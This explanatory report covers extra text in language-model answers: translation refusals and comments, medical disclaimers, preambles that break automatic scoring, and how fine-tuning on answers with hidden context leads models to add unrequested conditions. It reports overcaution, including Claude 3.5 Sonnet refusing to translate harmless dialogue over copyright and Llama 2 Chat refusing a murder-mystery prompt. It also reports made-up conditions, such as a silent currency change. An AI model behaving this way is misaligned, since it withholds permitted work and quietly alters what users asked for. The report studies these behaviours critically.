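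The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label three behaviours: refusing to translate, offering several translations, and adding comments. A manual check found that about 90% of the cases it flagged were correct. The share of source texts that triggered at least one of these behaviours in at least one model ranged from 5% for German to 13% for Czech. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed them most often, followed by Mistral Large and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4 and Aya23 almost never did.

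These are not rates of preambles alone. Refusal was the most common behaviour overall, and many of the comments came after the translation.

Models refused for three main reasons: perceived harm, perceived copyright, and text that was not ordinary language, such as web addresses, emojis and computer code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to safety and copyright. It declined to translate a line of dialogue about alarm clocks into German on the grounds that direct quotations and song lyrics might be protected. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large more often refused text that was not ordinary language. Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals and news for only 3%.

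By contrast, the model added comments and alternatives when the source text was short and gave too little context. In 83% of these cases it offered more than one translation, usually with a hint about when to use each. In the rest it gave one translation and explained its choices.

One such explanation revealed a hallucinated constraint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated a remark about a $699 budget model into German and noted that it had changed the dollar sign to a euro sign because euros are more common in German-speaking countries. Nobody had asked it to adapt the currency, and 699 dollars is not the same price as 699 euros. In the note, Claude also offered a version with the dollar sign. If a program had removed the note to tidy up the output, the reader would have had the wrong price and no warning.

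The extra text also changed which models appeared to translate best. The contest's organisers place models in the same group if their scores do not differ significantly. On MetricX, an automatic measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group for 2 of the 8 languages. After Briakou and colleagues removed every source text that had drawn a refusal or extra text from any of the models, Gemini was in the top group for 6.

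After the texts were removed, Gemini's Czech score improved from 2.73 to 1.71 (lower is better), while GPT-4's hardly changed, from 2.34 to 2.36. If the removed texts had been harder to translate, GPT-4's score should have improved too, so the difference must come largely from how Gemini responded to them.

Human ratings moved in the same direction. In German, Gemini's error score fell from 2.20 to 1.36, which moved it from the second group to the first, while GPT-4's went from 1.58 to 1.59. In Spanish, Gemini rose from the third group to the second. Raters marked the extra text inconsistently, as an addition, an omission or a failure to translate, with penalties between 5 and 25 points.

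Briakou and colleagues, who work at Google, conclude that the usual methods unfairly penalise verbose models such as Google's Gemini. This is convincing for a response that contains two good translations, but less so for refusals. A refusal leaves the user with no translation, so a ranking that excludes the refused texts overrates models that refuse. The filtered ranking shows how well the models translate when they don't refuse.

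Much of this text was also easy to prevent. The instruction to "output the translation and nothing else" reportedly works quite well.

### Disclaimers in medical answers

Since the translation study, several teams have counted disclaimers in answers about health. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, compared successive generations of models. They asked every model the same 500 medical questions, which people commonly type into search engines, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

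| Release year of the models | Average rate of disclaimers | Highest rate for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model) |
| 2023 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The researchers ran all the tests between February and April 2025, so the years refer to the models, not to what users saw at the time. The decline is clear by the last row but uneven. The 2022 figure rests on one model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, included disclaimers far more often than any model in the earlier rows. The subject also made a large difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on the safety of medicines, although mistakes there can be just as dangerous.

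Sharma and colleagues also report a fall from 19.6% to 1.05% for answers about medical images, but the 1.05% figure does not fit their other results. Among the 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, while the other three models gave almost none. A simple average over the four models is about 10%, so the rate still fell, but by much less than reported.

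Disclaimers are much more common under a broader definition that includes advice to see a professional. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025. They rated the strongest warning in each of the 908 answers on a scale from no disclaimer, through a general one, to urgent advice to see a professional. In 97% of the answers, the models advised seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms lasted or got worse.

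Grok 3 was in both studies. It gave no disclaimers in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second contained an explicit or urgent referral. The definitions alone could explain much of this gap, because "See your doctor about this" counts as a referral but not as a disclaimer. Newer models seem to have kept the referrals while dropping the remarks about being an AI. The questions also differed, since the first study used short search queries, which are less personal than the patient descriptions of untreated symptoms in the second.

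Some of those referrals were probably unnecessary. A doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice was enough, at least at first, for 77 of the 227 queries. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still explicitly told most of these patients to see a professional.

Other studies report disclaimer rates that are hard to reconcile. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found rates between 0% and 11.7% when they tested versions of the same model on mammograms. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), on low back pain, models gave disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers but only 28% of answers about images. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave one in every text answer and in no image answer.

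The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model adds disclaimers. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* reports that, for questions about the childhood illness Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o included cautionary statements in 1.3% of answers under one style of prompt and around 70% under another. Refusals can also vary by date. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026), refusals to recommend a remedy clustered on certain dates and in certain chatbots, which suggests that they depended more on the companies' updates than on the patients' complaints. A disclaimer rate is therefore informative only when compared with another from the same study, with the same prompts and the same definition of a disclaimer.

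### When a program reads the answer

A preamble that a person can skip may make a program fail. Software that expects JSON, a common data format, will reject a file that begins with "Here is the JSON you asked for". In a multiple-choice test, a scorer that takes the first letter of each response would record "As an AI, I would choose C" as answer A.

The same problem affects tests in which the model must supply a short answer. Fischer, Fürst and colleagues (2024), in *Question*, tested models on SQuAD2, a set of questions about passages from Wikipedia. One of the usual scores, exact match, gives credit only if the answer is identical to a reference answer, apart from capital letters, punctuation and articles. The other, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference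 answer's words that the model produced:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "Sure, your answer is Paris". The answer is correct, but its exact-match score is 0. Recall is 1, but precision is only 1/5 because four of the five words are surplus, so even the more lenient F1 score is just 1/3.

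Fischer and colleagues instructed the models to answer as concisely as possible. The Llama models often added courtesy phrases anyway, whereas GPT-4 Turbo followed the instruction well enough that its answers needed no correction. When the researchers removed such phrases with simple text patterns, all of the open models' scores rose greatly. They kept this clean-up light, so some correct answers were probably still marked wrong. For instance, the exact-match score of Llama 3.1 70B rose steeply once they allowed eight to ten characters of difference from the reference answer.

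Explanations caused a similar problem. Some SQuAD2 questions have no answer in the passage, and for these the models were supposed to write only "unanswerable". The Llama models sometimes tried to explain why the question had no answer. A person might welcome the explanation, but it counts as an error under exact-match scoring.

### When extra text helps

Some warnings matter. OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the case, because readers can mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's advice.

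The evidence that disclaimers change what people do is mixed. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 short exchanges between a patient and a chatbot, seven of which included a disclaimer. The disclaimer's effect on whether people would seek a second opinion varied between exchanges. The survey cannot isolate the cause, since the exchanges also differed in accuracy and tone and everyone saw them in the same order. Reis and colleagues cite one earlier study in which disclaimers made little difference and another in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a professional.

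A warning is most useful if it appears more often when the danger is greater, but general disclaimers do not always follow this pattern. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten fictional eye emergencies and found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1 gave a disclaimer and how often its advice was potentially harmful, so the disclaimer could not have helped a user tell which answers to distrust.

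In the study by Reis and colleagues, low-urgency queries made up about a third of the set but received only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals. Being told to go to hospital immediately therefore gave patients information about their own case, unlike a reminder that the speaker is an AI.

Offering alternative translations can also be better than giving only one. When asked to translate "more miniature stuff" into German, Gemini 1.5 Pro offered "mehr Miniaturkram" as the colloquial version and "mehr Miniatursachen" as the neutral one. It is unclear from the English phrase how informal the German should be, so a model that gave only one version would have had to choose a tone without telling the user.

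The same response would be a nuisance in software that inserts translations straight into a web page. Briakou and colleagues suggest a format that separates comments and alternatives from the main translation, so that a person can read them and a program can ignore them. In the first version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2024) proposed a simpler solution, a setting called "interactive" that developers could switch off to make the model leave out chatty text and most formatting. By default, the setting would be on, and the model would write in a chatty style and ask clarifying questions.

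Progress messages can be worth reading when a model works for a long time. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan before it finishes an answer, and OpenAI says users can then correct its course while it works. The user may not have asked for such a plan, but it can reveal a condition the model has added while there is still time to remove it. For example, the coding agent that decided to preserve old error messages could have included that goal in a plan, and the user could have told it that the task did not require this.

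## What fine-tuning changes: comparing models before and after

Researchers compare a tuned model with its base model to narrow down which stage of training produced a habit, such as opening with "Great question!". The two share the same pretraining, so any systematic difference between them must come from the later training or from different prompts. These comparisons give direct evidence about openings and disclaimers, but much weaker evidence about hallucinated constraints, partly because a condition can change an answer through a single word.

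### Comparing two models token by token

Lin and colleagues take an answer from the tuned model and check, one token at a time, whether the base model would have written the same thing. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always choosing the token to which it gives the highest probability.
2. For each position in the answer, the researchers give the base model the prompt and all the answer tokens before that position.
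3. The base model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
4. The researchers record where the tuned model's token ranks on the base model's list.

A position is unshifted if the token has rank 1, because both models would then choose it. The position is marginal if the token has rank 2 or 3, and shifted if it has rank 4 or beyond.

The rank does not reflect how strongly each model favours a token, so the researchers also measure the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities. With the tuned model first, it is

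$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}) = \sum_{v} P_{\text{tuned}}(v)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the models agree exactly. It is large if the tuned model favours tokens that the base model considers very unlikely.

Suppose a tuned model answers "What is the capital of France?" with five tokens, "Sure, it is Paris". The ranks in this example are invented.

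| Tuned model's token | Base model's first choice | Rank of the tuned model's token | Type of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Paris | 40 | Shifted |
| , | , | 1 | Unshifted |
| it | the | 2 | Marginal |
| is | is | 1 | Unshifted |
| Paris | Paris | 1 | Unshifted |

Three of the five positions are unshifted, one is marginal and one is shifted. Suppose that at the first position the tuned model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris" 0.1, while the base model gives them 0.002 and 0.5. The KL divergence is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.002) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 5.3$. At the last position, both models give "Paris" a probability close to 1, so the divergence is close to zero.

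In the answer "Sure, it is Paris", the four tokens of "Sure, it is" are surplus, but only "Sure" is shifted. Once the base model is given an answer that starts with "Sure", it continues in the same style. Without that word, it might have written only "Paris". The share of shifted tokens can therefore be much smaller than the share of the text that fine-tuning changed.

### Openers, connectives and disclaimers

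Lin and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 prompts, 800 of them ordinary requests and 200 testing how models respond to harmful ones. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were unshifted, meaning they were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, the researchers reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted, or outside the top three. That is slightly below the 7.8% implied by the Llama 2 figures.

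Llama 2 Chat was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The tuned models in the other two pairs, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, had only supervised fine-tuning and showed the same pattern, so supervised fine-tuning alone is enough to produce it.

The most frequently shifted tokens came from a few kinds of phrase. Some begin a greeting or acknowledgement, such as "Hello", "Thank", "Great" (as in "Great question") and "Of" (as in "Of course"). Others introduce a list or connect sentences, such as "Here" and "However". A third group appears in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember", which typically starts a closing reminder. The words that carry the facts mostly did not shift.

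The shift was largest at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's chosen token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and the KL divergence between the models kept falling after that. Part of this decline is probably due to the method, because at later positions the base model's context already contains a long passage in the tuned model's style.

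At a marginal position, the tuned and base models can differ in little more than word order. In an answer about who created Superman, the tuned model described "two American comic book artists and writers". For the word after "comic book", the tuned model gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. The base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists" 13%, so "artists" ranked third.

The two models received different prompts, which is a flaw in the comparison. Llama 2 Chat received a system message with instructions to be helpful, respectful, honest and safe, while the base model received only the question in a simple template. Some of the disclaimers and polite openers may therefore come from the system message and not from the training.

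Fine-tuning makes such openers the default, but base models can also produce them when prompted. Lin and colleagues gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three sample answers, each of which began with a greeting such as "Hello!" The base models then answered in the same style, including the greeting. With this prompt, base Mistral 7B scored higher than its fine-tuned version, at 4.63 against 4.44 out of 5.

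In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) repeated the token comparison on larger and newer models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B. They found that base models are least certain at the positions where tuned models differ from them. On mathematics problems, when base Llama 2 70B gave no token a probability above 10%, its token choice differed from the chat version's more than 90% of the time. This makes sense for openings, because an answer can begin in many ways and there is little to make the base model favor one.

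Fei and colleagues then tested how much these few tokens matter. A large base model wrote the answer, and a small tuned model supplied a word whenever the large one was uncertain, which affected about 10% of the tokens. This raised Llama 2 70B's average score on eleven benchmarks from 33.8 to 57.9, slightly above the 56.7 that its chat version scored.

In one example, the base model answered an arithmetic problem immediately and got it wrong. With help, the answer began "Sure, I'd love to help you with that" and later continued "So, let's start with", which led to a step-by-step solution and the right result. The first phrase was an ordinary preamble, but the second was part of working through the problem.

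### Why the token counts say little about added conditions

Lin and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. The counts support this well for openers and disclaimers, but a hallucinated constraint may barely change them. In the question about the best way from London to Paris, suppose the base model's first choice after "Take the" is "Eurostar" and its second is "coach". A tuned model that writes "coach" produces one marginal position. Every later token about the coach may be unshifted, because the base model would also predict those details once "coach" is in the text. The comparison would record almost no change, even though the answer now recommends a nine-hour coach journey instead of the train.

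The same research does include a few cases in which a tuned model added a condition. Llama 2 70B Chat refused a request for a creative twist for a murder mystery, saying it could not promote harmful or illegal activities, and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. The base model, prompted with the three sample answers, gave ten ideas. Its prompt also asked for safe and socially responsible answers, so a safety instruction alone does not explain the refusal. But this is a single case, and the chat model had also been through preference training.

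Fei and colleagues describe another possible case, in puzzles about a coin that several people either flip or leave alone. "Flip" here means to turn the coin over, but the large tuned models tended to answer that the chance of tails was 50%, as if each flip were a random toss. Base Llama 2 70B scored better on these puzzles than its tuned version (47.7 against 38.3), but base Gemma 2 27B scored worse than its tuned version (7.6 against 11.3), so the scores do not show that tuning introduced the misreading.

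### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Another weakness of comparing released models is that outsiders often do not know exactly how the developers trained them. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* by training the models themselves. They used no preference training, so any change came from supervised fine-tuning.

They compared two ways of doing it. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights of a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the tuned model uses

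$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. For a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the width of 8 that the researchers chose, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

The paper's abbreviations can mislead, because in it "SFT" means full fine-tuning only and "LFT" means LoRA. Both methods are forms of supervised fine-tuning.

Ghosh and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 2 (in three sizes), Mistral 7B and the small model Phi-1.5 on five datasets, ranging from LIMA, with 1,000 examples chosen for quality, to the Tulu V2 mix, with 326,000 examples. They tested the resulting models mainly on the 800 ordinary prompts from Lin and colleagues' set and on 216 medical prompts.

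LoRA changed the token probabilities only a little, and a larger dataset hardly increased the shift. Full fine-tuning changed them much more. The researchers also compared the first 5% of the tokens in each sentence (one token in a 20-token sentence) with the rest. With LoRA, the KL divergence was high in the first part and then dropped sharply, so LoRA mainly affected how sentences begin. This refines the earlier finding, which concerned the start of the whole answer. With full fine-tuning, the change was spread more evenly over the sentence.

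The tokens that shifted after LoRA were mostly connectives and other stylistic words, such as "However" and "typically", while those that shifted after full fine-tuning were words of every kind.

GPT-4 Turbo was the judge model, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The table shows its average scores out of 5 for Llama 2 7B after training on parts of the Tulu mix.

| Method | Training examples | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy |
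|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1,000 | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| LoRA | 326,000 | 3.85 | 3.72 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,000 | 2.17 | 2.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 326,000 | 3.24 | 3.35 |

LoRA fine-tuning on 1,000 examples did slightly better than full fine-tuning on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a model tuned with LoRA learns only how to start a response and draws the content from pretraining, whereas full fine-tuning damages the model's existing knowledge. They also call additional data ineffective for LoRA, but this is slightly overstated because helpfulness rose by 0.39 points.

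Much of the damage from full fine-tuning may be due to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The researchers used the same rate for full fine-tuning and LoRA, although full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one. After training on the Alpaca dataset, Mistral 7B scored 1.20 for factual accuracy with full fine-tuning and 4.29 with LoRA. The score of 1.20 is so close to the minimum that it suggests the training broke the model.

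Full fine-tuning can change a model broadly, but it does not have to. Developers of released chat models commonly train all the weights, yet the two supervised pairs in the earlier study had few shifted tokens.

### Copying the length of the examples

Fine-tuned models also copied the length of their training answers. The table gives average lengths in tokens for Llama 2 7B after full fine-tuning on each dataset.

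| Dataset | Training answers | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 2,504 | 1,164 |
| Dolly | 358 | 494 |
| Alpaca | 270 | 417 |
| LIMA with simplified answers | 523 | 542 |

LIMA takes many of its answers from online forums, where people wrote at length about subjects they knew well. A model that learns to write equally long answers has to fill them even when it has little information on the subject. When asked what Kevlar is made of, the model trained on LIMA described it as a synthetic fibre related to nylon, then listed supposed uses, including concrete, floor mats and stockings, and repeated the list until the answer broke off.

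To test whether the long examples caused this, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers to what each question needed, then trained a model on the result. The model described Kevlar as consisting of para-aramid fibres and added one sentence about its uses. It scored 3.70 for helpfulness and 3.16 for factual accuracy. Training on the original LIMA answers had led to scores of 2.47 and 2.32 with full fine-tuning, and 2.89 and 2.94 with LoRA. The paper's text describes the new model as fully fine-tuned, but its detailed results label it as LoRA. Both scores improved in either case.

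This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison with the base model, because the prompts stayed the same and only the example answers changed. It shows that extra text in the examples can cause extra text in the output. But training on the shorter, simplified answers did not give the model knowledge it lacked. When asked about extinct bears, it listed the polar bear, which is not extinct.

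### Tracing wrong phrases to the training data

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for the source of false statements. Four experts marked phrases in the models' answers that were wrong or did not help with the question. The researchers then searched the training data for these phrases and found about 72% of them. The experts read the training examples containing each marked phrase and judged whether those examples concerned a similar concept.

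One fully fine-tuned model answered that the smallest dog breed is the "Cheshire Cat", a name from a training answer about famous cartoon cats. It named Jim Henson as the creator of Superman, apparently because one training example asked who created *Sesame Street*. Asked how people got rid of hornets before insecticides were invented, it recommended a mosquito zapper. The same base model, fine-tuned with LoRA instead, answered all three questions sensibly.

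The experts traced 87% of 1,000 wrong phrases to a training example about a similar concept for full fine-tuning, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases for LoRA. The 87% is hard to reconcile with the search, which found only 72% of the phrases in the data, unless the 87% refers to phrases that the search had found.

The link to specific training examples is plausible but unproven. A large dataset contains many common phrases, so a person looking for a related example will often find one. The stated connection between the smallest dog and the cartoon cats was that "both instances talk about some form of animals". A direct test would be to remove the example about cats, retrain the model and repeat the question.

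The researchers instead reworded questions to avoid the shared concept. Two new versions of the dog question still produced the Cheshire Cat. A new version of the Superman question produced Chester Gould, which the paper counts as correct, although Gould created Dick Tracy.

Most of these errors are false facts, but two resemble added conditions. When asked for a template for a first-person LinkedIn profile, a model wrote that the user was a game designer and the co-founder of a company called Studio Roqovan. These details came from a training answer about a real person, and the template would suit nobody else. When asked to summarise a news report that said wage growth had slowed, a model included higher wages, an idea that appeared in a training answer about the economy. These examples suggest that fine-tuning can add conditions as well as facts, but the study does not measure how often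 this happens.

### When a prompt bans commas

*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models by adding a small restriction to each of 40 questions, such as how vaccines work. One restriction was "Do not use any commas in your response." Others banned colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or connectives such as "however". A judge model then compared the answers with and without the restriction side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered the subject.

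The table shows the average change in this rating across eight restrictions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers tested base versions of three of the seven models.

| Model | Tuned version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | −17.4% | −11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.9% | −8% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −34.7% | Not tested |
| OLMo 3 7B | −37.7% | Not tested |
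| Qwen3 30B | −37.9% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48.1% | +7% |

The tuned models often gave shorter answers even though none of the restrictions required it. When a prompt banned the word "the", Qwen2.5's explanation of vaccines shrank from 402 words to 55. The model acted as though the user had also asked for brevity, which would be a silent hallucinated constraint as this report uses the term. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues instead attribute the shortening to a failure of planning. In their view, tuning makes good answers depend on a few fixed templates, and a small restriction makes those templates unusable.

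The models could usually write a full answer under the restriction. When the researchers let a model answer freely and then asked it to rewrite the answer without commas or without "the", the Llama and Mistral answers kept 96% and 91% of their length. When these models had to follow the restriction from the start, they kept about half. Qwen's answers kept 59% with the rewriting step and 13% without it, so the restriction itself was also difficult for Qwen.

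The comparison with base models is less clear than it looks in the table. For Mistral, the gap between the two versions is only about six percentage points. Base models also had less room to drop, because their unrestricted answers scored around 6 out of 10, against 8 to 9 for the tuned models. The tuned Llama and Qwen models followed about 95% of the restrictions, but the paper gives no such figure for the base models. A base model that ignored a ban on commas would not score lower because of it. Some of the tuned models also had preference training, so even a clear difference would not show that supervised fine-tuning was the cause.

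A further test has a similar problem. The researchers predicted the length of an answer from the model's internal state just before it began to write. For the tuned models, the prediction explained 51% to 94% of the variation in length, while for two base models it was worse than guessing the average. But the prompts came with and without restrictions, and restrictions made the tuned models' answers shorter, so a predictor that only detected the restriction would also have done well.

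### How the judging changes the result

Most of the loss disappears when the judge rates each answer separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, restrictions lowered the average score by 3.5% in separate ratings and by 23.4% in side-by-side ratings. A short answer about vaccines can be accurate and clear, and without the longer version for comparison, the judge may miss what it leaves out.

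Part of this gap arises because the separate score combined informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, while the side-by-side figure covers only thoroughness. The judge also had instructions to use the full scale in the side-by-side comparison, which may have exaggerated differences. Still, ten human evaluators who compared pairs of answers without knowing which had a restriction found losses of 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen.

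Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also used GPT-4o to list the separate claims in each unrestricted answer and check how many appeared in the restricted one. Only 49.8% did. This figure probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would not contain identical claims either. When the prompt banned lists, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones and the judge rated them only 2.8% less thorough, but they contained just 59% of the original claims.

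### Asking a model to skip the preamble

One of the study's prompts instructed the model to start with the first substantive sentence, without a greeting or an opener such as "Certainly!" Although this instruction places no limit on the rest of the answer, Llama's answers became 17.6% less thorough and Qwen2.5's became 40.4% less thorough, with Qwen's average length falling from 448 words to 113. Other common instructions also lowered the ratings. Asking for a formal tone reduced them by 13% and 20%, and asking for cautious wording reduced them by about 26% for both models.

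Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the preamble triggers the detailed answer, so a model that cannot write its usual opener fails to produce that answer. If so, instructing a model to omit the preamble could do more harm than leaving it in.

However, the unrestricted answers printed in the paper have no such opener. Qwen's begins "Vaccines work by stimulating the immune system", and Llama's starts with a title in bold. If most answers began like this, the instruction had no opener to remove, and the loss must have another cause. The models may have treated "start directly" as a request to be brief. Blocking the opening words during generation, without changing the prompt, would separate the two explanations.

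## Why imitating answers can teach a model to add conditions

Token-by-token comparisons reveal little about added conditions, but the training loss gives a reason to expect them. The writer of an example answer often knows something the prompt leaves out, such as a length limit or who the reader is. A model trained to imitate the answer isn't given this information, but predicting its effects on the answer still lowers the loss. Theoretical work on imitation supports this argument, but most related experiments measure false facts, not added conditions.

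### The mixture that gives the lowest loss

Hidden context is information that shaped a training answer but is missing from the prompt paired with it. Let $c$ stand for this context, with "none" as one possible value. The training answers to a prompt $x$ then follow a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $p(c \mid x)$ is the share of writers who had context $c$ when they answered $x$, and $p(y \mid x, c)$ is the probability that such a writer produces the answer $y$.

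The SFT loss for one answer is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, because the token losses add up to it. Its average over the training answers to $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, depends only on the data. The second, the KL divergence between the data and the model, is zero only when the two match. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the whole mixture, including the answers that obey a condition missing from the prompt.

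Drawing an answer from this mixture is the same as picking a context $c$ at random, with probability $p(c \mid x)$, and then answering as a writer with that context would. The model behaves as if the prompt had stated $c$. More training data of the same kind would not fix this, since it would only bring the model closer to the mixture.

### An unstated 50-word limit

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 answers to questions such as "What is inflation?" The writers of 300 answers had instructions to stay within 50 words, and the other 700 writers had no limit and wrote about 200 words. None of the prompts mentions length. To keep the arithmetic simple, count each answer only as short or long, and let $q$ be the model's probability of a short one. The average loss is

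$$L(q) = -0.3 \ln q - 0.7 \ln(1 - q)$$

| Model's probability of a short answer | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 1.64 |

The loss is lowest at 30%, so a fully trained model gives three users in ten a 50-word answer they did not ask for. If the 300 prompts had included the words "in at most 50 words", the model could have predicted every length correctly. The loss in this simplified example would then fall to zero, and a user who set no limit would get a long answer.

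A real model does not choose the length in one step. Suppose half of the limited answers begin with "Briefly", but only 2% of the others do. Once the model has produced that word, the probability that the rest follows the limit rises from 30% to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.02} \approx 91\%$$

Always choosing the most probable token does not reliably remove the limit either. Suppose instead that 90% of the limited answers open with the same word, while the unlimited ones split evenly among four other openings. That word then has a probability of 27%, and each of the other four openings has 17.5%. The model would start a limited answer every time, although most of the training answers were unlimited.

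A short answer may be an acceptable default, but the same arithmetic applies to invented conditions, for example if 30% of the writers had in mind a traveller with little money or a reader who had never programmed.

The calculation describes the best possible fit to the data. A real model may stop training before it reaches that point, and later training may change the proportions. The prompt may also contain clues about whether the writer had a word limit. If the writers with a limit mostly answered questions about economics, the model can lower its loss further by shortening only its answers on economics. The added condition would then appear only on certain topics.

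### Imitating an expert who knows more

Researchers who train robots and other agents face the same problem when a learner copies an expert who has more information. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate it with two boxes, one of which contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so a model that learns from records of the expert's choices, but not from the information behind them, arrives at

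$$P(a) = \sum_{\theta} P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $a$ is the chosen box and $\theta$ is the location of the prize. This is the same mixture as before, with $\theta$ in place of $c$. The model opens a box at random, although the expert never did.

The model then makes a second mistake. In every record, the opened box held the prize, so once the model has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the hidden fact. The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, which leaves the probabilities for $\theta$ unchanged.

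A language model can go wrong in the same way after it writes "Since you are a beginner". In the training data, people who wrote those words usually had some reason to think the reader was a beginner. The model therefore continues as though the user were known to be one, when the only evidence is a phrase the model itself produced.

According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), a learner in this position averages over its uncertainty and acts randomly wherever the expert relied on the hidden information. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give an exact test, based on a causal diagram, for whether imitation is still feasible. In some cases that fail the test, numerical knowledge of the expert's behaviour can make up for the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable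 and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) cites a result that exact imitation is impossible in such settings without further assumptions.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a learner that can't see the expert's context can eventually match the expert's average performance if it acts for itself and remembers what happened, provided that early mistakes are not fatal. Learners that study only recorded demonstrations struggle to do this. Supervised fine-tuning also uses recorded answers, and a model that answers a single question gets no feedback before it finishes, although in a longer conversation the user can correct it.

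*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a better-informed copy of a model teaches a less informed one, offers the practical rule that the teacher's extra information is safe if the learner can infer it from what it will receive in use, and harmful if the learner has to presuppose it. For instance, a training answer can safely rely on a trip being in winter if the prompt gives the dates, but without them the model can only learn to assume winter.

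### Where hidden context comes from

Developers sometimes remove a prompt on purpose through context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as it would with it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes this method, which saves space and computing time. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains three Qwen3 models this way, using system prompts about medicine and safety.

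These methods show that training can move instructions from a prompt into a model's weights. The same thing could happen by accident if a company trained a model on answers written under a system message but left the message out of the dataset. The designers of these methods try not to leave the request underspecified. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) notes that the learner's shorter prompt usually still contains minimal information about the task.

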